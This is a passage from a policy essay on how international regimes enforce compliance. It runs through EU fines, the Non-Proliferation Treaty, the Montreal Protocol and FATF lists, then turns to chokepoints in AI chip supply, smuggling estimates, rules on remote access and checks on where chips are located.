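The European Union has no army to enforce its rules, but it can fine its members. The Commission begins with a letter of formal notice, which normally gives the government two months to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the Commission sends a reasoned opinion and can then go to the Court of Justice. A government that loses and still does not comply can face a second case and a fine, either as a lump sum or for each day of delay. Most disputes end long before that stage. The Brussels Times reported that one batch of first letters went to all 27 members over industrial pollution rules and to 26 over gas market rules. Defiance is unlikely to explain such widespread delays.

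Poland defied the Court twice in one year. In May 2021 the Court ordered it to stop digging coal at Turów, near the Czech border, while the judges considered a Czech complaint about the mine. Poland refused, and from September the Court fined it €500,000 a day. Poland kept the mine open throughout, and in February 2022 it paid the Czech side €45 million to settle the dispute. By then the fines had reached about €68 million.

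The second dispute concerned a chamber of Poland's supreme court that disciplined judges. The Court of Justice suspected that the chamber depended on the government and ordered Poland to suspend it in July 2021. That October, the Court fined Poland €1 million a day for not doing so. Poland abolished the chamber in July 2022 but left other disputed rules in place, so the Court later halved the fine instead of lifting it. By June 2023, when the case ended, Poland owed more than €550 million.

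Poland did not pay either fine voluntarily, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds Poland was due to receive. The EU's General Court upheld the first deductions in 2024. The Dutch union had to collect money from its provinces, while the Commission only had to send Poland less. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar distinction between collecting unpaid tax and withholding tax from wages.

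The fine probably mattered less than the money the EU was withholding. At a million euros a day, the fine came to less than 0.1 per cent of Poland's output over a year. The EU had also approved about €35 billion in grants and loans to help Poland recover from the pandemic, on condition that it changed how it disciplined judges. The daily fine would have taken about 96 years to reach that amount. Because the two pressures overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed to the abolition of the chamber.

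Even so, the government that had created the chamber never satisfied the Commission. Poland gained full access to the funds in 2024, after voters replaced that government. The Commission accepted the new government's plan for restoring the courts' independence, though Poland's president then blocked important parts of it.

Hungary has been harder to influence. In June 2024 the Court fined it €200 million, plus €1 million a day, for denying people a proper chance to claim asylum. Hungary did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money. A year later the policy was still in force.

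A central authority that needs a member's vote may also be tempted to relax its conditions. In December 2023 the European Commission released €10.2 billion to Hungary, citing Hungary's court reforms, one day before a summit at which Hungary could have vetoed EU membership talks with Ukraine. The European Parliament thought the reforms were inadequate and sued the Commission.

The EU can fine a government because it pays that government more than the fine, and because the government wants to stay in the EU. Poland receives far more from the EU budget than it contributes. A treaty body funded by its members' contributions has no such payments to withhold.

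### Unable or unwilling

In *The New Sovereignty* (1995), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes doubted that penalties are the best way to make governments keep treaties. They argued that governments mostly intend to keep the treaties they sign. Each government can remove terms it cannot accept during years of negotiation, and its officials then find it easier to follow the agreed rule than to reconsider it every day. Breaches happen mainly because a treaty is unclear, a government lacks money or skilled staff, or large economic changes take time. Reporting, discussion and technical help deal with these causes. Sanctions also hurt the countries that impose them, and strong countries seldom face them.

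George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that most governments comply with most treaties, but argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that governments often sign treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. If a country plans to build 100 missiles, it will have no trouble obeying a limit of 100. They called the size of the change a treaty requires its *depth*. A limit of 20 would be much deeper, and the country would gain far more by cheating. They therefore expected deep treaties to need stronger penalties, and thought the good record of compliance with shallow treaties proved little about how to enforce deep ones.

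Counting breaches cannot settle this dispute, since both sides expect few. Knowing what governments would have done without the treaty would help more, but nobody can observe that directly. The EU's experience suggests that each side is right about different cases. The late pollution rules fit the Chayeses' account, but Poland's failure to close its mine does not, because Poland understood the order and could have obeyed it. Jonas Tallberg found in *Paths to Compliance* (2002) that the EU gets good results by combining help and clarification with the threat of court action.

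The kind of technology matters too. The Chayeses were explaining most breaches, and they knew that a few governments cheat on purpose. A treaty on fishing quotas or air pollution can survive those few. But for a weakest-link risk, one deliberate breach may do more harm than a hundred late reports, so it may be dangerous for the central authority to rely only on a method that suits the typical offender.

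### How large a penalty has to be

A government that weighs only costs and benefits faces the same sum as a factory owner deciding whether to risk a fine. But its chance of being punished has two parts, because other governments may detect a breach and still do nothing. It will keep the rule if:

chance of detection × chance of a penalty after detection × size of the penalty > gain from the breach

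Suppose a government gains 10, in any unit, by breaking a rule, and the others have a 50 per cent chance of detecting the breach. If they impose the penalty in only a quarter of the cases they detect, the government has a 12.5 per cent chance of being penalised. The penalty must therefore exceed 10 ÷ 0.125, or 80, to deter it. For a deeper rule, where the gain from cheating is 100, the penalty must exceed 800.

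| Chance of detection | Chance of a penalty after detection | Penalty needed for a gain of 10 | Penalty needed for a gain of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 80 | 800 |
| 90% | 25% | 44 | 444 |
| 50% | 100% | 20 | 200 |
| 50% | 2% | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In this example, getting members to act reliably on inspectors' findings helps more than improving the inspectors. If a veto reduces the chance of a penalty to zero, increasing the penalty won't deter violations.

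The option to withdraw sets an upper limit on the penalty. If membership is worth 50 to a government, it will leave rather than accept a penalty above 50. At the odds in the first row, the threat of a 50 penalty deters only breaches that gain less than 6.25. Members can exceed this limit only with penalties that also apply to countries outside the treaty, such as a trade ban.

An offender's friends can block a decision to fine it. Payments that depend on proof of good conduct can avoid this problem, because a deadlock over whether to pay leaves the offender without the money. If an offender has a 50 per cent chance of being detected and always loses the payment when it is, a yearly payment of just over 20 would deter a yearly gain of 10. But somebody has to pay that amount every year to members that behave well.

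The calculation does not cover a government that expects to be overthrown or invaded unless it breaks the rule, because the gain may then outweigh any penalty. The calculation also assumes that a penalty can still follow the harm. If a breach could start a pandemic, the threat of a penalty has to deter even the first breach.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, offers benefits to countries that give up nuclear weapons. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had tested a bomb before 1967: the United States, Russia (then the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. It confirms the other members' right to peaceful nuclear technology and calls on countries able to share that technology to do so. All parties also promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, though the treaty sets no date.

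Many members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty complain that they have kept their promise not to build a bomb while the nuclear powers have failed to disarm. Nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90 per cent of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total is far below the peak of about 70,000 in the 1980s, but the last treaty limiting the two largest arsenals expired in February 2026, and some countries are adding weapons. A country that breaks its promise can face sanctions, but a nuclear power that fails to disarm faces only criticism.

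Outsiders have also obtained part of what members were promised. India never joined the treaty, and it tested nuclear weapons in 1974 and 1998. In 2008 the main exporters of nuclear technology agreed to let it buy reactors and fuel for civilian use, after the United States urged them to. India accepted inspections of its civilian plants and kept its weapons. The deal may have brought some of its reactors under better control, but it made access to civilian nuclear technology a weaker reason to join the treaty.

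The treaty has no penalties of its own. If inspectors report a breach, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can find the country in non-compliance and report it to the UN Security Council. The Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and can authorise force. Either step needs nine of 15 votes and no veto from the five permanent members, the same five countries the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons. They can use their vetoes to protect themselves and their friends, as Baruch feared in 1946.

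Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must explain those events to the Security Council but does not need anyone's permission.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors start work until 1992. They soon found that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two undeclared waste sites that might have shown how much it had separated, and a month later North Korea announced it would leave the treaty. After talks with the United States, it suspended the withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect.

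The United States and North Korea reached a deal in October 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium plants and let inspectors monitor them, in return for 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and a promise of two modern power reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but neither side delivered everything it had promised. The reactors fell years behind schedule, and in 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. The oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors that December.

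In January 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the other 89 days of the 90-day notice period in 1993. The IAEA reported it to the Security Council the next month, but the Council took no action. The Council first imposed sanctions in October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. It tightened them several times, and by the end of 2017 they banned most of the country's exports, but North Korea had tested five more bombs by then. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

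North Korea could withstand this pressure because it already traded little with most of the world and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. North Korean artillery could also reach Seoul, so an attack to stop the programme was extremely dangerous even before the country had a bomb. The payments achieved more than the penalties while they lasted, since the plutonium plants produced nothing during the freeze. However, a government that keeps the ability to restart its plants can ask for more payment to stop them again.

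Lawyers have tried to make leaving the treaty less attractive. In 2009 the Security Council affirmed that a country remains responsible for breaches it committed before it withdrew. Suppliers can also write contracts that require a country to return equipment if it leaves. Neither measure would have done much in North Korea's case, because the country had built its main plutonium reactor itself.

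### Iran stays

Iran has remained in the treaty, and its case shows what penalties can do to a country with more to lose. The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy*, published by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC, traces the sanctions that followed, from a ban on sensitive nuclear trade in December 2006 to wider limits on arms and finance by 2010. American sanctions did more economic damage because they also threatened foreign companies that dealt with Iran.

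Under pressure from sanctions, Iran agreed in 2015 to cap its uranium enrichment at 3.67 per cent, far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons, and to accept closer inspections. In return, the UN, the United States and the EU lifted their main nuclear sanctions. If a party to the agreement complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. This *snapback* rule meant that Russia could veto new sanctions on Iran but not the return of the old ones, which any permanent member could secure by vetoing continued relief.

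The United States left the agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them a year later and was enriching some uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. A penalty loses its purpose if it is imposed whether or not the target obeys, and Iran's leaders had reason to doubt that a new promise would protect them.

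On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board again found Iran in non-compliance, because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran's parliament then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to the Iranian news agency Mehr. The law made inspections depend on conditions such as the safety of Iran's plants and scientists and respect for its right to enrich uranium.

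Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback in August 2025, and UN sanctions on Iran returned at the end of September. Russia and China could not veto the return, but they joined Iran in calling it illegal. A rule can therefore formally restore sanctions without making the target's largest trading partners apply them.

Iran still allowed some inspections despite the pressure. In November 2025 the head of the IAEA (2025) told its board that inspectors were back in the country and had visited many of the facilities that the bombs had missed. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again. President Trump said the war was meant to stop Iran from developing a nuclear weapon, according to the Associated Press' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026).

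A ceasefire followed in April and a provisional deal in June. In the Associated Press' *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026), American officials said the draft would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium and the United States to waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The two sides soon disagreed about the order of events, much as the Americans and Soviets had in 1946. According to the Associated Press' *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating* (2026), the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, signalled that inspectors would visit the enrichment sites under the provisional deal, while an Iranian diplomat said they would come only after a final one.

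The deal collapsed over control of the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. By 1 December the United States was blockading Iranian ports, and The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reported a months-long stalemate.

The formal route did not produce results either. On 9 September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and both can veto any new sanctions. AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) quotes an International Crisis Group analyst who called the referral "an exercise in futility". Russia and China also opposed the agenda of a Council meeting at which Grossi spoke about Iran. Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear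 inspectors immediate access* reported that the agenda passed by 11 votes to two, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

Bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, and in October Grossi saw no sign that Iran was repairing its damaged sites. But the agency lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Before the first attacks, it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site but does not know how much survives elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

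The IAEA said in a report of 13 November that its inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. It could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Iran's deputy foreign minister had ruled out access to the damaged sites until the war ended permanently and Iran's conditions were met (Asharq Al-Awsat). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the strikes (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes*, 2026).

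Iran may be refusing to admit inspectors to hide an attempt to save material for a bomb. It may also fear that whatever they learn will help the next air raid. The refusal would look the same in either case. The treaty offers no protection to a member that is attacked while inspectors are still checking its plants.

Iran's threat to leave the treaty has also grown. On 23 November the head of the Iranian parliament's security committee said that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal bill once the state had decided, according to TASS's *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. Some lawmakers openly want a bomb to deter further attacks and argue that the treaty never gave Iran the civilian technology it promised, as Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports. By the start of December, Iran had not decided to leave. If it left, the IAEA would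 lose its legal right to inspect there, so the other members have some reason not to push Iran out.

Iran has faced several measures between the two outcomes Hamilton expected, which were force and no enforcement at all. Sanctions helped to produce an agreement that limited its nuclear programme for several years. The United States later used force outside the treaty, without the Security Council's authority and alongside Israel, which has never joined the treaty.

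### A review that needs everyone's consent

Members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only if nobody objects. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without one. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft forward because he saw no chance of agreement. He said a very important reason was a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that, according to diplomats, the United States insisted on language about Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

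The negotiators had already removed a mention of Iran's non-compliance, every expression of concern about North Korea's weapons, and a direct call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits. Because the text required unanimous approval, the accused country and its accuser could each block it.

The 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without a final document. Members last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). Viet called the result "disastrous for this regime". In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) thinks that a single regional quarrel caused each deadlock and that review conferences should not focus on such quarrels. That might produce more final documents, but a review that avoids the hardest cases would provide less evidence of whether members obey the treaty.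 The treaty stays in force without a final document, and no country has followed North Korea in leaving it so far.

### The ozone fund and the trade ban

The Montreal Protocol made joining affordable and used trade restrictions to make staying outside expensive. From the start, its members agreed to stop trading the controlled chemicals with non-members, and they later banned imports from non-members of some products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators. When few countries belong to such a treaty, outsiders can still trade these goods with most of the world. Once the large economies have joined, outsiders can trade them only with one another, and each new member leaves the rest with fewer trading partners.

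Members also had a reason to carry out this threat, because blocking a rival's exports helped their own manufacturers, who were paying for the change to safer chemicals. Threats to impose sanctions are usually less believable because most sanctions hurt the country that imposes them.

The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet the first deadlines, but India and China stayed out. They had done little to damage the ozone layer and did not want to pay for replacing cheap chemicals. In 1990 the richer members agreed to set up a fund to cover the added cost of switching, and China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since provided more than $4 billion. Every UN member now belongs to the protocol.

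Russia tested the system in the mid-1990s, when its economy had shrunk and it said it could not stop making the chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The other members demanded a timetable and restricted its exports, while international donors paid to close its factories. Production ended in 2000. The case does not clearly support either the Chayeses, who would point to the money, or Downs and his colleagues, who would point to the restrictions, because both were used.

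The protocol also benefited from circumstances that a treaty cannot create. Few companies made the chemicals, and the largest of them could profit from selling substitutes. Strict control was in the rich countries' own interest because a thinner ozone layer would have caused many more skin cancers among their people. Paying poorer countries to join cost little compared with that damage.

Payments can also increase the harm they are meant to reduce. Under a separate climate scheme, factories could earn credits for destroying a waste gas with a strong warming effect. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss (2015) found that some Russian plants then produced much more of the gas, apparently to earn credits for destroying it. The ozone fund reduced this danger by paying the cost of changing over, with agreed limits on future production.

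### Lists that frighten banks

The G7 group of rich countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it later took on the financing of terrorism and of weapons programmes. It has no treaty, court or fund. It writes standards for banks and governments, and more than 200 countries and territories have promised to follow them. Experts from other countries check each government's laws and how well they work.

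FATF can publicly list a country that does badly and does not improve. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix their weaknesses by a deadline. The "black list" names the most serious cases, and FATF asks other countries to take extra precautions against them or, for the worst, to limit financial dealings.

Banks impose much of the penalty by asking more questions about payments from a listed country, charging more or ending the relationship. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), an International Monetary Fund paper by Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, estimated that money flowing into a country falls by an average of 7.6 per cent of its yearly output after grey-listing. The exact figure is uncertain because listed countries usually have other problems that could also drive investors away.

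Pakistan was on FATF's grey list from June 2018 to October 2022. To get off it, the government had to complete 34 tasks, and it passed new laws, seized assets and prosecuted leaders of armed groups it had long tolerated. China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had opposed the listing at first, but once China and Saudi Arabia dropped their objections, Turkey could not block it alone. China could have vetoed a penalty in the Security Council on its own.

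Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) that market pressure explains why listed countries pass the required laws faster. Banks apply that pressure for their own reasons, especially fear of American regulators. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay almost $9 billion for moving money through the United States on behalf of countries under American sanctions. A foreign bank that loses access to dollars can hardly do international business. FATF's lists therefore depend partly on one member's power over a service that everyone needs, a position close to Holland's among the Dutch provinces.

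Governments listed by FATF know what they have to do, how FATF will check it and what they will regain. This arrangement suits a country that wants foreign investment and can change its laws. Smaller and poorer countries are more exposed to listing. The United States never appeared on either list, although for years it was slow to make companies reveal their true owners.

Better laws do not always reduce crime. Ronald Pol (2020) estimated that worldwide controls on money laundering take less than 0.1 per cent of criminals' money. His figure is rough, since nobody knows how much money criminals have, but it fits the warning of Downs and his colleagues that governments may comply with a standard without changing much that matters.

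North Korea and Iran have been on the black list for years. Most international banks already refuse to deal with either country, so both have little business left to lose by staying on the list.

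## Controlling scarce inputs instead of governments

American regulators could punish a French bank without the French government's help because the bank needed dollars. A scarce physical input can give a central authority similar power over a technology. Such an input is a *chokepoint* if few makers can supply it, users have no ready substitute, and its units can be traced after they are sold.

When a technology depends on a scarce input, a central authority can regulate the input's makers instead of the buyers' governments. A government that wants to break a rule on AI can tell its own officials not to enforce it, but it cannot order a foreign factory to sell it chips. Nobody could control cannabis this way, because almost anyone can grow it.

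A chokepoint is weaker when several governments share it, because a buyer needs only one of them to let a sale through. Suppose 17 countries each have a company that makes the input, and each government has an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping a forbidden sale. A buyer who tries all 17 has a 58 per cent chance of getting the input from at least one.

### Milling machines for Leningrad

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris. It started work in 1950 and eventually had 17 members, but had no treaty or inspectors. The members agreed on lists of goods to restrict, and any of them could veto an exception. Each government issued licences and punished offenders under its own law.

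In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four large computer-controlled milling machines. They went to a shipyard in Leningrad and could carve propellers for quieter submarines. CoCom's export-control lists covered the machines, so the company told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting a simpler model. Kongsberg, an arms maker owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them.

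An employee of the trading company that had arranged the sale exposed it by writing to CoCom in late 1985. Japan's government at first found nothing wrong, and acted only under American pressure. A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, then about $16,000, and gave two managers suspended sentences. The US Congress barred the company from the American market for three years.

It is unclear how much the machine tools helped, since Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the tools arrived. Norwegian police also found that companies in other CoCom countries had sold the Soviet Union similar tools. Machine tools were therefore a poor chokepoint, because too many companies made them and no one could track a machine after it was shipped. CoCom probably did more to slow Soviet computing, though other problems in the Soviet economy may also have slowed it. CoCom closed in 1994,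 and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, gives no member a veto over another's sales.

### Centrifuges in parts

India's 1974 nuclear test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 member governments. They agreed to sell reactors, enrichment equipment and other listed goods only if the buyer let the IAEA inspect how it used them. The group decides by consensus, and each government enforces the guidelines on its own exporters.

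Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Pakistan then bought parts instead of whole machines, often from European companies. Many of the parts had ordinary industrial uses and were not on export control lists. The countries that supplied nuclear technology did not agree on a list of dual-use goods until 1992, after Iraq had bought parts in much the same way.

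Khan later sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. For the Libyan order, his associates had a Malaysian factory make thousands of centrifuge parts and shipped them through Dubai. Malaysia did not belong to the suppliers' group, and the factory's owners denied knowing what the parts were for. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network, and in October 2003 German and Italian authorities diverted a ship carrying the parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December.

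The network had got around the controls by setting up a new manufacturer outside the suppliers' group. Even so, Libya had received almost none of the fast-spinning rotors, the hardest parts of a centrifuge to make. One component that is very difficult to make may remain a chokepoint after the others no longer are. In 2004 the UN Security Council ordered every country to adopt export controls, including those that had never joined the suppliers' group, though many of these lacked the staff to carry them out.

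### The chips and the machines behind them

Advanced AI chips meet the first two conditions better than any of these goods. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, and TSMC manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's in Taiwan. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print the finest patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Three companies, two of them South Korean, supply almost all of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that chip manufacturing is among the most complex industrial processes ever developed and that new methods have historically taken decades to mature. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt advanced AI.

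Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required a licence to send the most powerful chips to China, even when the chips never enter the United States. Under a *foreign direct product rule*, American export law applies to goods made abroad with American technology. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC uses a lot of that technology, so its factories in Taiwan have to obey American law. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended this approach to more chipmaking equipment.

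The first version restricted a chip only if it met several conditions at once, so Nvidia got around it with two models, the A800 and H800, that were nearly identical to the banned ones but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) reports that BIS banned those models too in 2023, and that Nvidia then designed the weaker H20.

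Policy then changed direction several times. The US government required a licence for the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction in July, and China then restricted imports of the chip. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the proceeds. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but that none had shipped by then. Nvidia said in November that it had halted H200 shipments to China.

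### How many chips get through

The weak point in this kind of control is tracing inputs after they are sold. *5G CATS* (2026), a technical proposal to curb chip trafficking, notes that export controls govern sales but do not verify where chips end up. It cites the case of a California server business owner whom US authorities arrested on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that he used false paperwork to send more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. In such cases, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

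*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of how much computing power has been smuggled into China. It measures computing power in *H100-equivalents*, each equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, and combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news investigations about chips leaving legitimate channels, reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, and raises it to allow for undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each one sells. Combined, they give a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025, about a third of the computing power inside China and 3 per cent of the world's.

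Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist had earlier estimated the total for 2024 in work for the Center for a New American Security, and CNAS (2025) describes some of their evidence. A search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings for controlled chips. The stock the sellers claimed implied about 100,000 H100s, a figure the report itself calls patchy and probably unreliable. The analyst Aqib Zakaria then extended their estimate to 2025. Epoch converted all three into the same unit, with 90 per cent ranges in brackets:

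| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | – | – |
| Zakaria | – | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement among the three estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because Zakaria built on the first estimate and Epoch took some of its assumptions about sellers from it. Epoch's result also depends heavily on a guess about what share of smuggling is discovered, which it puts between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had confirmed 100,000 smuggled chips, the true number would be 1 million at the low rate and 125,000 at the high one. About nine tenths of the alleged total comes from two cases, one involving employees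 of the server maker Supermicro and the other the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, and no court had settled either when Epoch wrote.

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Countries often count trade differently, but large-scale smuggling would produce a gap of this size.

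The controls still have some effect despite smuggling on this scale. China's leading developers would probably have bought far more chips if they could have done so openly and at the normal price. But a treaty that assumed little smuggling would start with an inaccurate inventory of chips.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Epoch says it is possible that none of these reached China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with American export controls.

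The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to the government's account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and inspected a site with the Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month. The department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which makes export licences very hard to get, until 23 November 2026. Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, complained about the delay, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

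Export controls on chips are hard to enforce once the chips are sold abroad. In October 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia's technology, was helping Chinese companies evade the controls. Nvidia said it had found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

A control that works through one company is vulnerable to whatever happens there. Nvidia knew its customers far better than BIS did and earned money from every sale, so the US government has the same kind of principal-agent problem as the EU's AI Office. The US also needed Singapore's cooperation to see the machines. A chipmaker can refuse a sale without foreign help, but inspecting a chip that is already in another country requires cooperation from someone there.

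### Renting instead of buying

Chinese companies could use advanced AI chips without smuggling them. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips in the early 2020s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there rented computing time to customers in China. The chips stayed in the data centres, so no export took place. BIS had advised that providing computing power as a service fell outside its rules.

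On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close this gap, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the main terms:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will give companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo access to more than a set amount of computing power. Subsidiaries of such companies count too.
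- The duty continues after the sale, so a data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence as well.
- Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence unless the user belongs to an American company and the exporter files monthly reports.

Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the limit equals about 750 H100s. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, 750 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. A customer renting just under the limit from each of 100 data centres could reach that threshold in about 39 days. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share their work, but officials would have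 to discover the sharing.

The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) observes that BIS had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access, which suggests it thought it lacked that authority. BIS now claims that its 2023 rules already banned some of these rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the agency's assertions about past deployments contestable. In its announcement, BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It is unusual for an agency to say this about its own rule, and WilmerHale interprets it as a sign of a split within the government.

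Washington is also pressing the host countries. The Commerce Department may respond to governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, and Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. These measures bring the members' officials back into a system that was meant to work without them.

### Checking where a chip is

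Location checks could make chips more traceable without meters inside them. A trusted computer queries the chip and measures how long its signed reply takes. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be no more than 1,000 km away. If the computer is in Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. A smuggler could make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but could not make it look nearer without stealing the key that signs the reply.

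The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House in May 2025, would require such checks on exported chips. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to a press release cited in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). By the end of November it was still not law, and members of Congress were trying to add a revised version to the annual defence bill. Nvidia has built its own location software and announced in November that it would require some overseas cloud companies to verify where their chips are. *5G CATS* proposes using mobile phone networks to authorise chips.

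A chip that never connects to the internet sends no reply to a location check, so inspectors would still have to find out whether it was stolen, broken or in a secure building. The check also doesn't show who is using the chip, since a processor in Malaysia passes whether its customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing.

### Switching off a model

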